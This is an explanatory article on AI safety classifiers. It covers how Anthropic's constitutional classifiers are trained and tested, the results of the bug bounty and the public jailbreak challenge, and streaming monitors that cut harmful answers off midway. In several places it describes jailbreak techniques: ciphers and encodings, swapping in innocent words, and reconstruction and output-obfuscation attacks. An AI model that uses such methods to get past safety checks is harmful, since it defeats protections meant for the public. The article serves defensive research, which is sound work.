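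This is strong evidence against relying on off-the-shelf filters, but weaker evidence against the argument from encoding. PAIR writes its requests in ordinary language and surrounds them with invented circumstances, such as a novelist who needs a realistic plot. The answers were probably readable, and the filters passed them anyway. The filters may have applied a different standard of harm from the model that graded the attacks. Or the invented setting may have changed the answer as well as the request. Encoding a request in Base64 can leave the recipe in the answer unchanged, but asking for a scene in a novel may produce the recipe as dialogue between two cooks. An output classifier can be unaffected by new ciphers and still miss harmful advice in a form it has not learned to recognise.

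### Harm that the answer does not contain

Even a perfect check of the answer can miss harm that lies in the user's purpose. PARDEN failed on a request for a review that would manipulate customer ratings for money. The model wrote a five-star review and repeated it when asked. A satisfied customer could have written the same words, so only the request showed that the review was fraudulent.

Such cases were rare in the data that Zhang, Zhang and Foerster used, at 4 of 520 harmful requests. They considered adding a filter on the request to catch them. If each filter wrongly flags a share b of harmless cases, and the two make their mistakes independently, the combined share is

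2b − b²

With b at 2%, false alarms nearly double, to just under 4%. A second filter would also catch some attacks that the first one missed, so its benefit would go beyond four fake reviews. But Zhang, Zhang and Foerster doubted that it was worth adding for the fake reviews alone, since a user can lie and ask for a review of a meal they enjoyed. A careful fraudster would do that, but many people state their purpose openly.

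The problem is more serious with dual-use information, which has both harmless and harmful applications. An explanation of how a door lock works is useful to a locksmith, a curious teenager and a burglar. If all three receive the same text, a classifier that reads only the text must either block it for the two honest readers or allow it for the burglar too. More training cannot fix this, because the classifier's input doesn't include the information that distinguishes the three cases.

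Developers can instead decide how much detail is acceptable for any reader. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained its models this way. Earlier training taught models to judge the intent behind a request and then either comply or refuse. The newer method rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe output according to its severity, so a borderline question may get a general explanation without steps someone could act on. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5, which was trained with this method, was safer on dual-use questions and more helpful than the earlier o3.

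Purpose still matters in many cases. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) presents the same task with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose, and counts full help, limited help and refusal as the respective correct responses. Models that looked safe on average often handled the matched versions inconsistently, and some changed their response after a slight rewording. Unlike those models, an output classifier cannot read the stated purpose, so its builders have to set one standard for everyone. For weapons that could kill thousands, they can set a strict standard and accept that some legitimate researchers will be refused. For locks and restaurant reviews, a standard strict enough to stop every misuse would block many ordinary answers.

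## Constitutional classifiers: how they are trained and what the first tests found

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are strict about one narrow subject, help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Sharma and colleagues described the method in January 2025. The developers write a constitution, which is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. Language models turn this list into examples used to train two classifiers, one for the request and one for the answer.

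### From written rules to training examples

The published constitution covers chemical weapons. Its harmful half includes activities such as obtaining restricted chemicals, producing them and getting around export controls. The list of restricted chemicals comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The harmless half includes topics such as school chemistry, household cleaners and the chemistry of baking.

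The builders then work in four steps:

1. An unguarded model, here a version of Claude trained to be helpful but never trained to refuse, writes requests in every category.
2. The same model writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request, and another model throws out any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software rewrites these texts in many forms. It translates them, paraphrases them, varies the system prompt, recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines several of these changes. Each text keeps its label, because its meaning has stayed the same.
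4. The builders add harmless requests and answers from a separate pool and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

The third step adds encodings to the training data. A classifier trained on one request in many forms, always with the same label, learns to rely less on how the request is written. The written rules also make the system quick to extend, because the builders can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

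For the first prototype, Sharma and colleagues also used automated red teaming, in which a language model attacked the system to find its weaknesses. The model received descriptions of known jailbreaks, outlined a whole conversation, and filled in the outline stage by stage, which produced long attacks spread over several messages. Many attacks that looked successful had drifted away from the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer to the plain question. They balanced these with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

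All this made up less than 2% of the training data. The next version left it out because the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels less reliable.

### Why the rules list harmless things

For comparison, Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers on harmful examples and a large pool of ordinary text, with no rules about what to allow. They found that adding examples generated from such rules improved robustness by over 40%.

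A list of permitted topics helps to catch attacks because it lets the builders set a lower threshold τ. If a classifier gives a high score to every question about solvents, the builders have to raise τ to avoid blocking chemistry students, and more attacks get through. Harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones teach the classifier to score the students' questions lower, so the builders can lower τ again.

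The harmless half of the constitution has three parts. The longest part covers harmless chemistry. Another lists harmful acts unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is supposed to ignore them and leave them to the model's own refusals. The third lists harmless topics outside chemistry, and several use wording from the harmful rules, such as "purification of natural gas" and "scaling up production of agriculture". These overlaps presumably keep the classifier from treating a word like "purification" as a warning sign by itself. Leaving out any of the three parts made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In early experiments, the team also reduced false alarms by adding categories that a previous version had wrongly blocked, then retraining.

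The idea has spread beyond Anthropic. The constitution behind *HaloGuard 1.0* also lists legitimate contexts to protect, including journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. Its developers use these contexts to generate harmless requests that have the same topic and vocabulary as harmful ones and differ only in intent.

The starting model matters for a similar reason. Sharma and colleagues got the best classifiers from a model that had only been pretrained. A model with refusal training has already learned a notion of harm that can conflict with the narrower written rules. For example, it may treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous.

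### Two classifiers with different jobs

The output classifier scores the answer token by token, so the service can stop a harmful answer midway.

The input classifier looks for harmful requests and also helps keep the answers readable for the output classifier. It is instructed to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or some other form of encryption, whatever the coded message contains, and any conversation so obscured that nobody could tell what it is about. These rules effectively ban all coded conversation, so they also cause false alarms when the content is harmless.

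The developers knew that this division of labour leaves a gap. A user can ask for an answer in Base64 without teaching the model the encoding, so either the input classifier has to recognise the request for an encoded answer or the output classifier has to detect harmful content in the encoded text.

### A bounty for breaking the prototype

To test the prototype, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, most of them chosen from 800 applicants, and counted 183 as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Each participant received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried to find a single strategy that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all of them. The programme offered up to $15,000 per report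 and paid $95,000 in total.

The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they learned which of their answers had counted as successes and could then submit a report once more. Someone trying to build a weapon would not get this feedback.

The team estimated the participants' hours from usage logs, calibrated against 69 survey responses. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range, and even that could be too high if people overstated their hours in the survey.

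Language models graded the answers. An unguarded model answered each question several times, and another model extracted the key points from those answers and combined them into a rubric with one mark per topic. The pass mark was half the unguarded model's average score.

The participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. None contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining all of their reports. One report at first seemed to contain answers to all ten, but this was due to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

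This is a strong result, but the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that refuses so much will also block many attacks. The bounty therefore shows that a very strict pair of classifiers can withstand months of skilled effort, but it is much weaker evidence about a pair that customers would tolerate.

The scores of the best reports may also overstate how useful the answers were, because these attackers mostly exploited the grading. Some replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vaguer ones, so that the model answered a harmless question whose answer shared vocabulary with the rubric. Others got the model to write very long answers, which earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues read some of the high-scoring answers and judged many of them to be much less useful than the unguarded model's. They were judging their own system, but the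 explanation is plausible, since a rubric that checks for key phrases doesn't measure whether they add up to working instructions. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks, which keep the harmful request explicit.

### Does it matter if only some questions get through?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal of the contest, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. By that standard, the prototype had gaps, since more than 30 reports contained a successful jailbreak for the easiest question and four contained one for the hardest.

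Sharma and colleagues defend their goal with a simple model of a weapons project. It has N steps, and the project fails if any step fails. With full help from an unguarded model, a novice completes each step with probability 0.95. With half the detail, the probability is 0.5. They assume that the attacker does as well as their best participant and gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

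0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the chance of completing the whole project is 0.77ᴺ, compared with 0.95ᴺ without safeguards. For 50 steps, this works out at about 2 in a million instead of about 8%. The team's own simulation gave a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on N. For a project with five steps, the same formula gives 27% instead of 77%, a much less comforting difference. The model also assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake, whereas a real person could ask a follow-up question and try again. Sharma and colleagues call it an illustration for these reasons. It supports concentrating on universal jailbreaks when the task is long and complicated, but Willison's objection still applies to shorter tasks and to attackers who lack only one or two pieces of information.

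### What each part contributed

After the bounty, Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the participants' queries and ran them against several setups.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training or classifiers | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is surprisingly low for a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues suggest that participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unguarded model no longer gave the harmful answer.

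The team reported no figure for the output classifier alone, so the table can't show whether the input classifier blocks more attacks than the output classifier does. Many attacks would probably trigger either one, and the table counts all of these as blocked by the input classifier because it was added first. Adding the output classifier removed about three quarters of the remaining successful attacks, so it caught attacks that the input classifier missed.

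The team also ran the queries against retrained classifiers for the same subject. These let fewer attacks through than the original pair and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The result is encouraging, but the participants had written their attacks against the original classifiers and could not adapt them to the new ones.

### A version that customers could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that covered only chemical weapons, with a longer list of harmless topics, more training data, more kinds of rewriting and new thresholds. They tested it with automated attacks. The two evaluations are easy to confuse because they appear in the same paper, but they differ in almost every respect.

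| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
| Starting model for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller |
| Source of the attacks | People in a paid contest | Software that combines known tricks |
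| Detail needed for a success | Half the unguarded model's score | About a quarter of its usual topics, and at least two |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% in total | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The attacks came from the same set of ten disguised questions that the team used to compare input and output classifiers. To make them, software combined several kinds of disguise and discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unguarded model. Before grading, a language model turned disguised answers back into plain English, so an answer in Base64 could still count as a success.

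Adding both classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks from 86% to 4.4%. No single method of disguise got answers to all ten questions. The 86% isn't comparable to the 14% in the previous table, because the software had already removed attacks that don't work, while the bounty sample included many of them.

The published accounts don't make clear how many of the attacks behind the 4.4% figure were among the 5,681 held-out attempts, whose methods were missing from the training data. The paper describes the attacks as held out, but Anthropic describes a set of 10,000 prompts, too many to have come from the 5,681 alone. The figure is therefore good evidence that the system can handle a wide mix of disguises, but somewhat weaker evidence that it can handle entirely new ones.

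In three experiments, the classifiers caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms when the team used larger models, more training data, or more kinds of rewriting. So a builder who can't predict the next encoding can still prepare for it to some extent by training a larger classifier on more kinds of rewritten text.

The team also tested a simpler alternative, instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, in one variant with 32 worked examples. Although the trained classifiers started from a smaller model, they blocked more attacks and refused fewer ordinary requests. They also cost less to run.

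### What the checks cost

The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations on Anthropic's chat service, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

People asking about chemistry were refused more often. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from a public collection, Sharma and colleagues found that the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% on GPQA, whose questions are hard even for people with doctorates. A small classifier may not understand an advanced question well enough to classify it as harmless. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes, which supports that explanation. The errors most affect working chemists, who have some of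 the best reasons to use the model.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from 1,000 real exchanges, in which the input averaged 19,323 tokens and the answer only 607. Input on this scale probably includes pasted documents and earlier messages. The two classifiers are the same size, and each has to read its own side of the exchange once, so the input classifier's share of the extra reading is

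19,323 / (19,323 + 607) ≈ 97%

On these figures, checking the answer added almost no computing, and checking the request accounted for nearly all of the increase. The estimate assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, after it is complete, and uses Anthropic's list prices to approximate computing use. The split would be very different for a service where people send short questions and get long answers.

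### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, in order. Almost 14,000 people tried. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 who passed at least the first question. Together, they spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

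Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants passed them in the last two days, and one of the four, a team of two, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another winner's method was a borderline case, because the winner had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and rework the method somewhat for others. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

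The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated persistent attackers and fixed the weaknesses they found. Still, participants found a universal jailbreak within a week, whereas testers had found none in the prototype.

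Anthropic's list of the attackers' most successful strategies begins with ciphers and encodings that got around the output classifier, and also includes swapping harmful words for innocent ones. These attackers exploited the output check's dependence on a readable answer. Some of them must also have got past the input classifier's ban on codes.

### Into service

Anthropic put the method into regular use in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons. Their constitution had a middle category, between forbidden and clearly harmless, for uses that could be legitimate but still relate to the danger. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking, which helps researchers avoid false alarms.

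The company also planned for jailbreaks it had not foreseen. When someone reports a new one, a language model writes many variations on it, and the developers train a classifier on these, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks. This works well against attacks of the same type and less well against others.

That same month, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues later reported attacks on a system that guarded the same model with separate input and output classifiers. In 695,000 queries, attackers found 13 jailbreaks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and the attackers reported that these took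 an average of 27 hours to find. The thresholds were set so that the system would refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, whereas the prototype that nobody had fully broken refused 44% of its traffic.

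## Stopping an answer while it is being written, and the delay this adds

Most chat services stream their answers, so a check on the answer has to work before the model has finished writing. This is difficult because an answer can start well and turn harmful later. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people who want to poach anyway. A check that has seen only the opening has no grounds for stopping the answer, and the user can read the guide as soon as it appears.

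### When to run the check

A service can check the complete answer before showing any of it. It can also check the text in short batches and release each batch only once it passes. Or it can show each token as soon as it is generated, run the check alongside, and cut the answer off if the check flags a problem.

Checking the complete answer before showing any of it is the safest option, but users notice the delay. NVIDIA, which offers a toolkit for adding checks to language models, timed 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its *Working with Streaming Output* reports that the first text appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds when the service showed text immediately, and after 3.68 seconds when it checked the whole answer first. The longest waits were 0.93 and 7.42 seconds. (NVIDIA gives no unit, but these are evidently seconds.)

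The other two options depend on three numbers. Suppose the model writes r tokens a second, each batch has B tokens, and one check takes c seconds. If the service holds each batch back, the wait for the first text is

D = B/r + c

on top of the time the model needs to start writing. If the service shows text at once, the worst case is a harmful passage that starts with the first token of a batch. The user then sees the whole batch, plus whatever the model writes during the check, which comes to

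E = B + r·c

tokens. At 50 tokens a second, with batches of 20 and a 0.1-second check, holding batches back delays the first text by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 seconds. Showing text at once exposes up to 20 + 5 = 25 tokens, or about 19 words. The table gives the same calculation for other batch sizes and an answer of 500 tokens.

| Tokens per batch | Delay of the first text, if the service holds batches back | Most harmful tokens shown, if it shows text at once |
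|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 seconds | 6 |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 25 |
| 200 | 4.1 seconds | 205 |
| 500 (the whole answer) | 10.1 seconds | 500 |

If the service checked the answer after every token, it would have to run five checks at a time, because a new token arrives every 0.02 seconds and each check takes 0.1 seconds.

The delay doesn't grow as the answer gets longer, because the model writes the next batch while the classifier checks the last one. After the first half second, a batch of 20 tokens arrives every 0.4 seconds, which is much faster than people read, so holding back small batches delays the user very little.

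But both formulas assume that the classifier detects the harm in the same batch where it starts. If it needs three more batches, the service will already have released the earlier ones as harmless. The classifier has to get better at judging unfinished text, because running it faster doesn't reduce the number of batches it needs.

### What the providers offer

Companies that sell access to models often let developers choose whether text is checked before users see it. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a default mode that collects text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. In asynchronous mode, users see each token immediately while the filter runs separately. Microsoft guarantees only that a warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of writing at the speed in the example above.

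Microsoft illustrates the asynchronous mode with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The model starts streaming the lyrics, and the filter for copyrighted material stops the output only after checking a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters. The developer still pays for the tokens generated up to that point.

At first, customers needed Microsoft's approval to use the asynchronous mode. It is now open to everyone, according to Microsoft's more recent guide, *Content streaming*. Microsoft suggests it for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends the default mode for uses such as customer chatbots in regulated industries. Microsoft expects developers who choose the asynchronous mode to remove offending text from the user's screen themselves, but the user may have read or copied it by then.

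Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has the same two modes and also holds text back by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the user may already have received it. A separate setting controls how often the check runs, and the default in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is every 50 characters, or about 12 tokens. A longer interval means fewer checks but larger chunks of text.

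NVIDIA's toolkit checks the whole answer unless the developer turns streaming on. With streaming on, the default settings described in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* send tokens to the user before checking them. Each check covers 200 tokens plus the 50 before them, which helps it catch harmful passages that begin in one chunk and end in the next. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the check more context, while chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but are more likely to miss harmful passages split between chunks. A check that covers 250 tokens at a time may still miss harm that builds up over several pages.

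NVIDIA used these default settings for its timing test, so the 0.55 seconds is the wait for unchecked text. Holding back each 200-token chunk until it was checked would have made the wait longer.

OpenAI's guardrails library for developers also checks the whole answer by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes streaming as fast but less safe. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when one of the company's classifiers stops an answer midway, the developer receives the partial text with a refusal marker and has to reset the conversation before continuing.

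### Why half an answer is harder to judge

The simplest streaming filter takes a classifier trained on complete answers and runs it repeatedly on the text so far. Li and colleagues tested this with classifiers they had trained from three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers when run on the complete text and 12% when run on the text as it grew. False alarms rose from 2% to 21% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 7% to 37% for the one with 7 billion.

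Li and colleagues blame the mismatch between training and use, since these classifiers were trained only on complete texts. Repeated checking probably contributes too, because a false alarm at any check stops the answer. If each of 25 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 2.5% of harmless answers would be cut off. Successive checks cover mostly the same text, so the real increase should be smaller, but a threshold that works for complete answers can still be too low for streaming. Rereading the answer from the beginning at every check also adds computation.

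A streaming classifier should therefore be trained on unfinished answers, but these are hard to label. For example, it is unclear whether the words "First, take a" should count as harmful if the rest of the answer is harmful.

### Anthropic's method: the same label for every prefix

To train their output classifier, Sharma and colleagues gave every prefix of an answer (the text from the start up to some token) the label of the complete answer. The classifier is a language model with a value head, a small added layer that turns the activations at each token into a single number z. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Because the classifier can store its earlier computations, each new token needs only one more step.

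For an answer with T tokens t₁ to t_T and a label y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, training minimises the loss

L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k)), summed over k = 1 to T

L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Training on it maintains the classifier's ability as a language model, which helps prevent it from fitting its examples too closely. L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which penalizes wrong probabilities. For a harmful answer it is −log p, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.3. For a harmless answer it is −log(1 − p), which reverses those losses.

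With this labelling, even the word "The" at the start of a harmful answer counts as harmful. The classifier's scores can still be reasonable despite such crude labels, because "The" also opens many harmless answers. The classifier gets the lowest loss by giving "The" a score equal to the share of answers starting with it that turn out harmful.

Sharma and colleagues had two ways to compute p. They could use the score of the current token alone, or the highest score so far. The difference matters because the service can't undo a stop. Suppose the classifier gives these scores to the first four tokens of a harmless answer about cleaning an oven, and the threshold is 0.5:

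| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the current token | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Highest score so far | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Although the classifier's last score was a correct 0.1, the service would have stopped the answer at the second token, when the score reached 0.7, and the user would never have seen the rest. Using the highest score so far accounts for this mistake. It also increases the penalty in training, because the 0.7 now counts at every later token as well. The total cross-entropy for the four tokens rises from about 1.6 to 3.7, so the classifier learns to raise its score only when it is confident. In a harmful answer, the same rule lets the score fall during a harmless sentence without penalty, provided it has already been high.

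Using the highest score so far gave better classifiers, but it could make training unstable. Only the highest-scoring token gets corrected, while all the others teach the classifier nothing. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one method to the other:

p = (1 − ω) · σ(z_k) + ω · max σ(z_j), with the maximum taken over j ≤ k

The weight ω starts at 0, so every token contributes at first, and rises steadily to 1 after three quarters of training.

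### Marking the harmful words

Li and colleagues wanted labels for individual words, so that a classifier could learn where in an answer the harm is. They built FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 requests and answers, in which almost 13,000 of the answers are harmful. Two ways of finding the harmful words more directly gave poor results. One compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored model assigned to each word, and the other asked a strong model to point out the harmful words.

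Li and colleagues settled on a much simpler method. A language model labels each sentence as harmful or harmless, and software then marks the content words in every harmful sentence, such as its nouns, verbs and adjectives. In "Hide the stolen money in the garden", this would mark "garden" as well as "stolen". They acknowledge that such labels miss some of what makes a text harmful. By this measure, about a third of the words in harmful answers are harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly throughout.

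Their classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, reads the request and the answer so far, and scores each new token. During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and an extra term in the loss keeps the two consistent. If the complete answer is harmful, at least one token should be too. With c_hol as the score for the complete answer and c_tok as the highest token score, this term is

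L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok)

If c_hol is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.2, the term is about 1.3. If some token also scores 0.9, the term drops to about 0.1. The developers need the second scorer only for training and remove it afterwards.

The monitor stops an answer once k tokens have scored above the threshold. In the tests, raising k increased the share of flagged answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. A children's service might choose a small k and accept more false alarms, while a customer helpdesk might choose a larger one.

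The table compares the monitor with the whole-answer classifiers from the previous test. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Size of the classifier | Whole-answer classifier on complete answers | The same classifier on growing answers | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
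| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

At the two smaller sizes, the monitor nearly matched a classifier that had read the whole answer. It beat the 7-billion-parameter classifier, but that classifier did worse than both of its smaller versions, so its training may have gone badly.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. The harmful answers in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is about 75 words. A user could read that much before the monitor stops the answer, though some of it may be a harmless introduction.

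The test set for these results came from the same collection as the training data, which makes high scores easier to reach. The largest monitor also stopped 2.3% of harmless answers. On a service with a million harmless answers a day, that would be 23,000 interruptions.

### Forecasting where an answer is going

Another way to label an unfinished answer is to see how it might continue. This is the idea behind StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built at the Japanese company SB Intuitions. They define the right score for a prefix as the average harmfulness of its likely continuations:

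V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[ O(x, y₁…y_t followed by a continuation) ]

Here x is the request, y₁ to y_t are the answer's tokens so far, and O is an existing safety classifier that scores the completed answer from 0 to 1. There are too many possible continuations to average over, so four language models each write four, and the average of O's 16 scores is the training target.

For example, if 12 of the 16 continuations of "To get into your neighbour's house unseen, first" are advice for burglars and score 1 each, and the other four are refusals or jokes and score 0, the target is their average, 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number directly. It generates no continuations when in use, so the sampling adds work during training but does not add to the delay.

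Kavumba and colleagues criticise giving every prefix the label of the finished answer, because this marks openings such as "The" as unsafe. Such labels partly average out over many examples, but this works best for short, common openings, since few training answers share the same first hundred words. Sampling 16 continuations of each prefix gives a separate estimate for each one. This is a plausible advantage, but Kavumba and colleagues could not test it against Anthropic's classifiers, which are not public.

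They compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained to find the token at which an answer has already become unsafe. Both versions in the table have 8 billion parameters. Each stops an answer only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, so that a single stray score doesn't stop it.

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped by the end of the first harmful sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
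| Harmful answers stopped later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Harmful answers never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Average F1 on six collections of answers | 81.9 | 80.4 |

StreamGuard, which judges answers as they appear, scored 1.7 points below the best whole-answer classifier in the comparison, which averaged 83.6. These scores are lower than the Streaming Content Monitor's, but the tests were harder because they came from six collections with different definitions of harm. StreamGuard only narrowly beat a smaller version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which averaged 81.0 and outscored the larger version.

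The timing figures come from 813 harmful answers, 91% of which are harmful from the first sentence. The test therefore shows that StreamGuard catches such answers, but it includes few that turn harmful late, like the one about poaching. "On time" is also a lenient standard, because the user may have read the whole harmful sentence before the answer is stopped.

StreamGuard stops harmful answers earlier when it is trained to forecast more pessimistically. When Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it stopped 95.1% of harmful answers on time and missed only 3.8%. But false alarms on the harmless lookalikes rose from 4.5% to 6.8%, and the average F1 fell to 79.0.

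In the timing tests, streaming guards took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the slowest took slightly less time than a model with 8 billion parameters takes to write one token, so the user sees only a couple of tokens between the first unsafe verdict and the stop. Most of the harmful text that the user sees appears before the classifier recognises the harm.

The main results for StreamGuard and the Streaming Content Monitor don't include separate figures for encoded requests. Both systems read the request along with the answer, so a new encoding could affect their scores even when the answer is in plain language. Anthropic's output classifier avoids that problem by reading only the answer.

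### How much gets out before the stop

Sharma and colleagues ran most of their automated tests on complete answers. A classifier can pass such a test and still fail in use if it flags an answer only after the user has read the important part. To measure this, they re-examined 10,000 answers from their jailbreak tests, of which the system had blocked 96.7%. When only the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut the answer at the token where that classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model then compared each fragment with what an unguarded model would have written.

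It judged 117 of the fragments harmful, or 1.17% of the 10,000 attacks. The 10,000 include attacks that the input classifier blocked, which could not have produced a fragment, so the share of late stops must be higher among the answers that only the output classifier blocked. Sharma and colleagues don't report that share. The system also let 330 attacks through entirely. Even if all of those produced harmful answers, late stops would account for about a quarter of the attacks that gave the user anything harmful.

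The measurement assumes that the text stops at the token where the classifier flags it. A real service may stop later. During the prototype's bounty, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens, or about 96 words, after the flag. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers should test the software around a classifier as thoroughly as the classifier.

Microsoft's asynchronous mode allows a delay of about 250 tokens by design, twice as much as that error let through. This may be acceptable for a writing assistant, where the worst result is that the user briefly sees a rude paragraph. For weapons, a few sentences can contain the detail that a safeguard is supposed to withhold, so it makes more sense to hold text back. A service that always withholds the latest 100 tokens can discard them when the classifier fires, including text that looked harmless when the model wrote it. At 50 tokens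 a second and with a 0.1-second check, this would delay the start of each answer by about 2.1 seconds.

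## When the answer is disguised too: reading request and answer together

Stopping an answer early helps only if the classifier can tell that the answer is harmful. The case for checking answers assumed that they arrive in plain language. But an attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer. If M(x) is the plain answer to a request x and d is the disguise, the output classifier has to score

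d(M(x))

and d can be any rewriting that the model is able to carry out. A classifier trained on plain answers is then in the same position as an input filter facing a new cipher. The attacker loses little by this, provided they can undo the disguise afterwards. What limits them is the model, which has to keep up the disguise and still get the answer right.

### Two ways around separate classifiers

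In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described two classes of attack that got past Anthropic's older system, which checked the request and the answer with separate classifiers.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful question into pieces, scatters them through a harmless text such as program code, and has the model reassemble the question and answer it. Each piece looks innocent, so the input classifier would have to recognize that together they form a question. If a plain answer would trigger the output classifier, the attacker also asks the model to disguise its answer.

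In output obfuscation, attackers get a model to disguise its answer. In Anthropic's tests, they got models to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with those of harmless products, or to express dangerous ideas through metaphors and riddles.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the weakness to checking the request and the answer separately when the attack depends on the link between them. The input classifier checks the instructions for the disguise but not the model's answer, leaving the output classifier to check the disguised answer without the instructions that explain it. Sharma and colleagues had built a ban on codes into the input classifier, but it evidently missed some of these attacks.

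### Disguises that only the request explains

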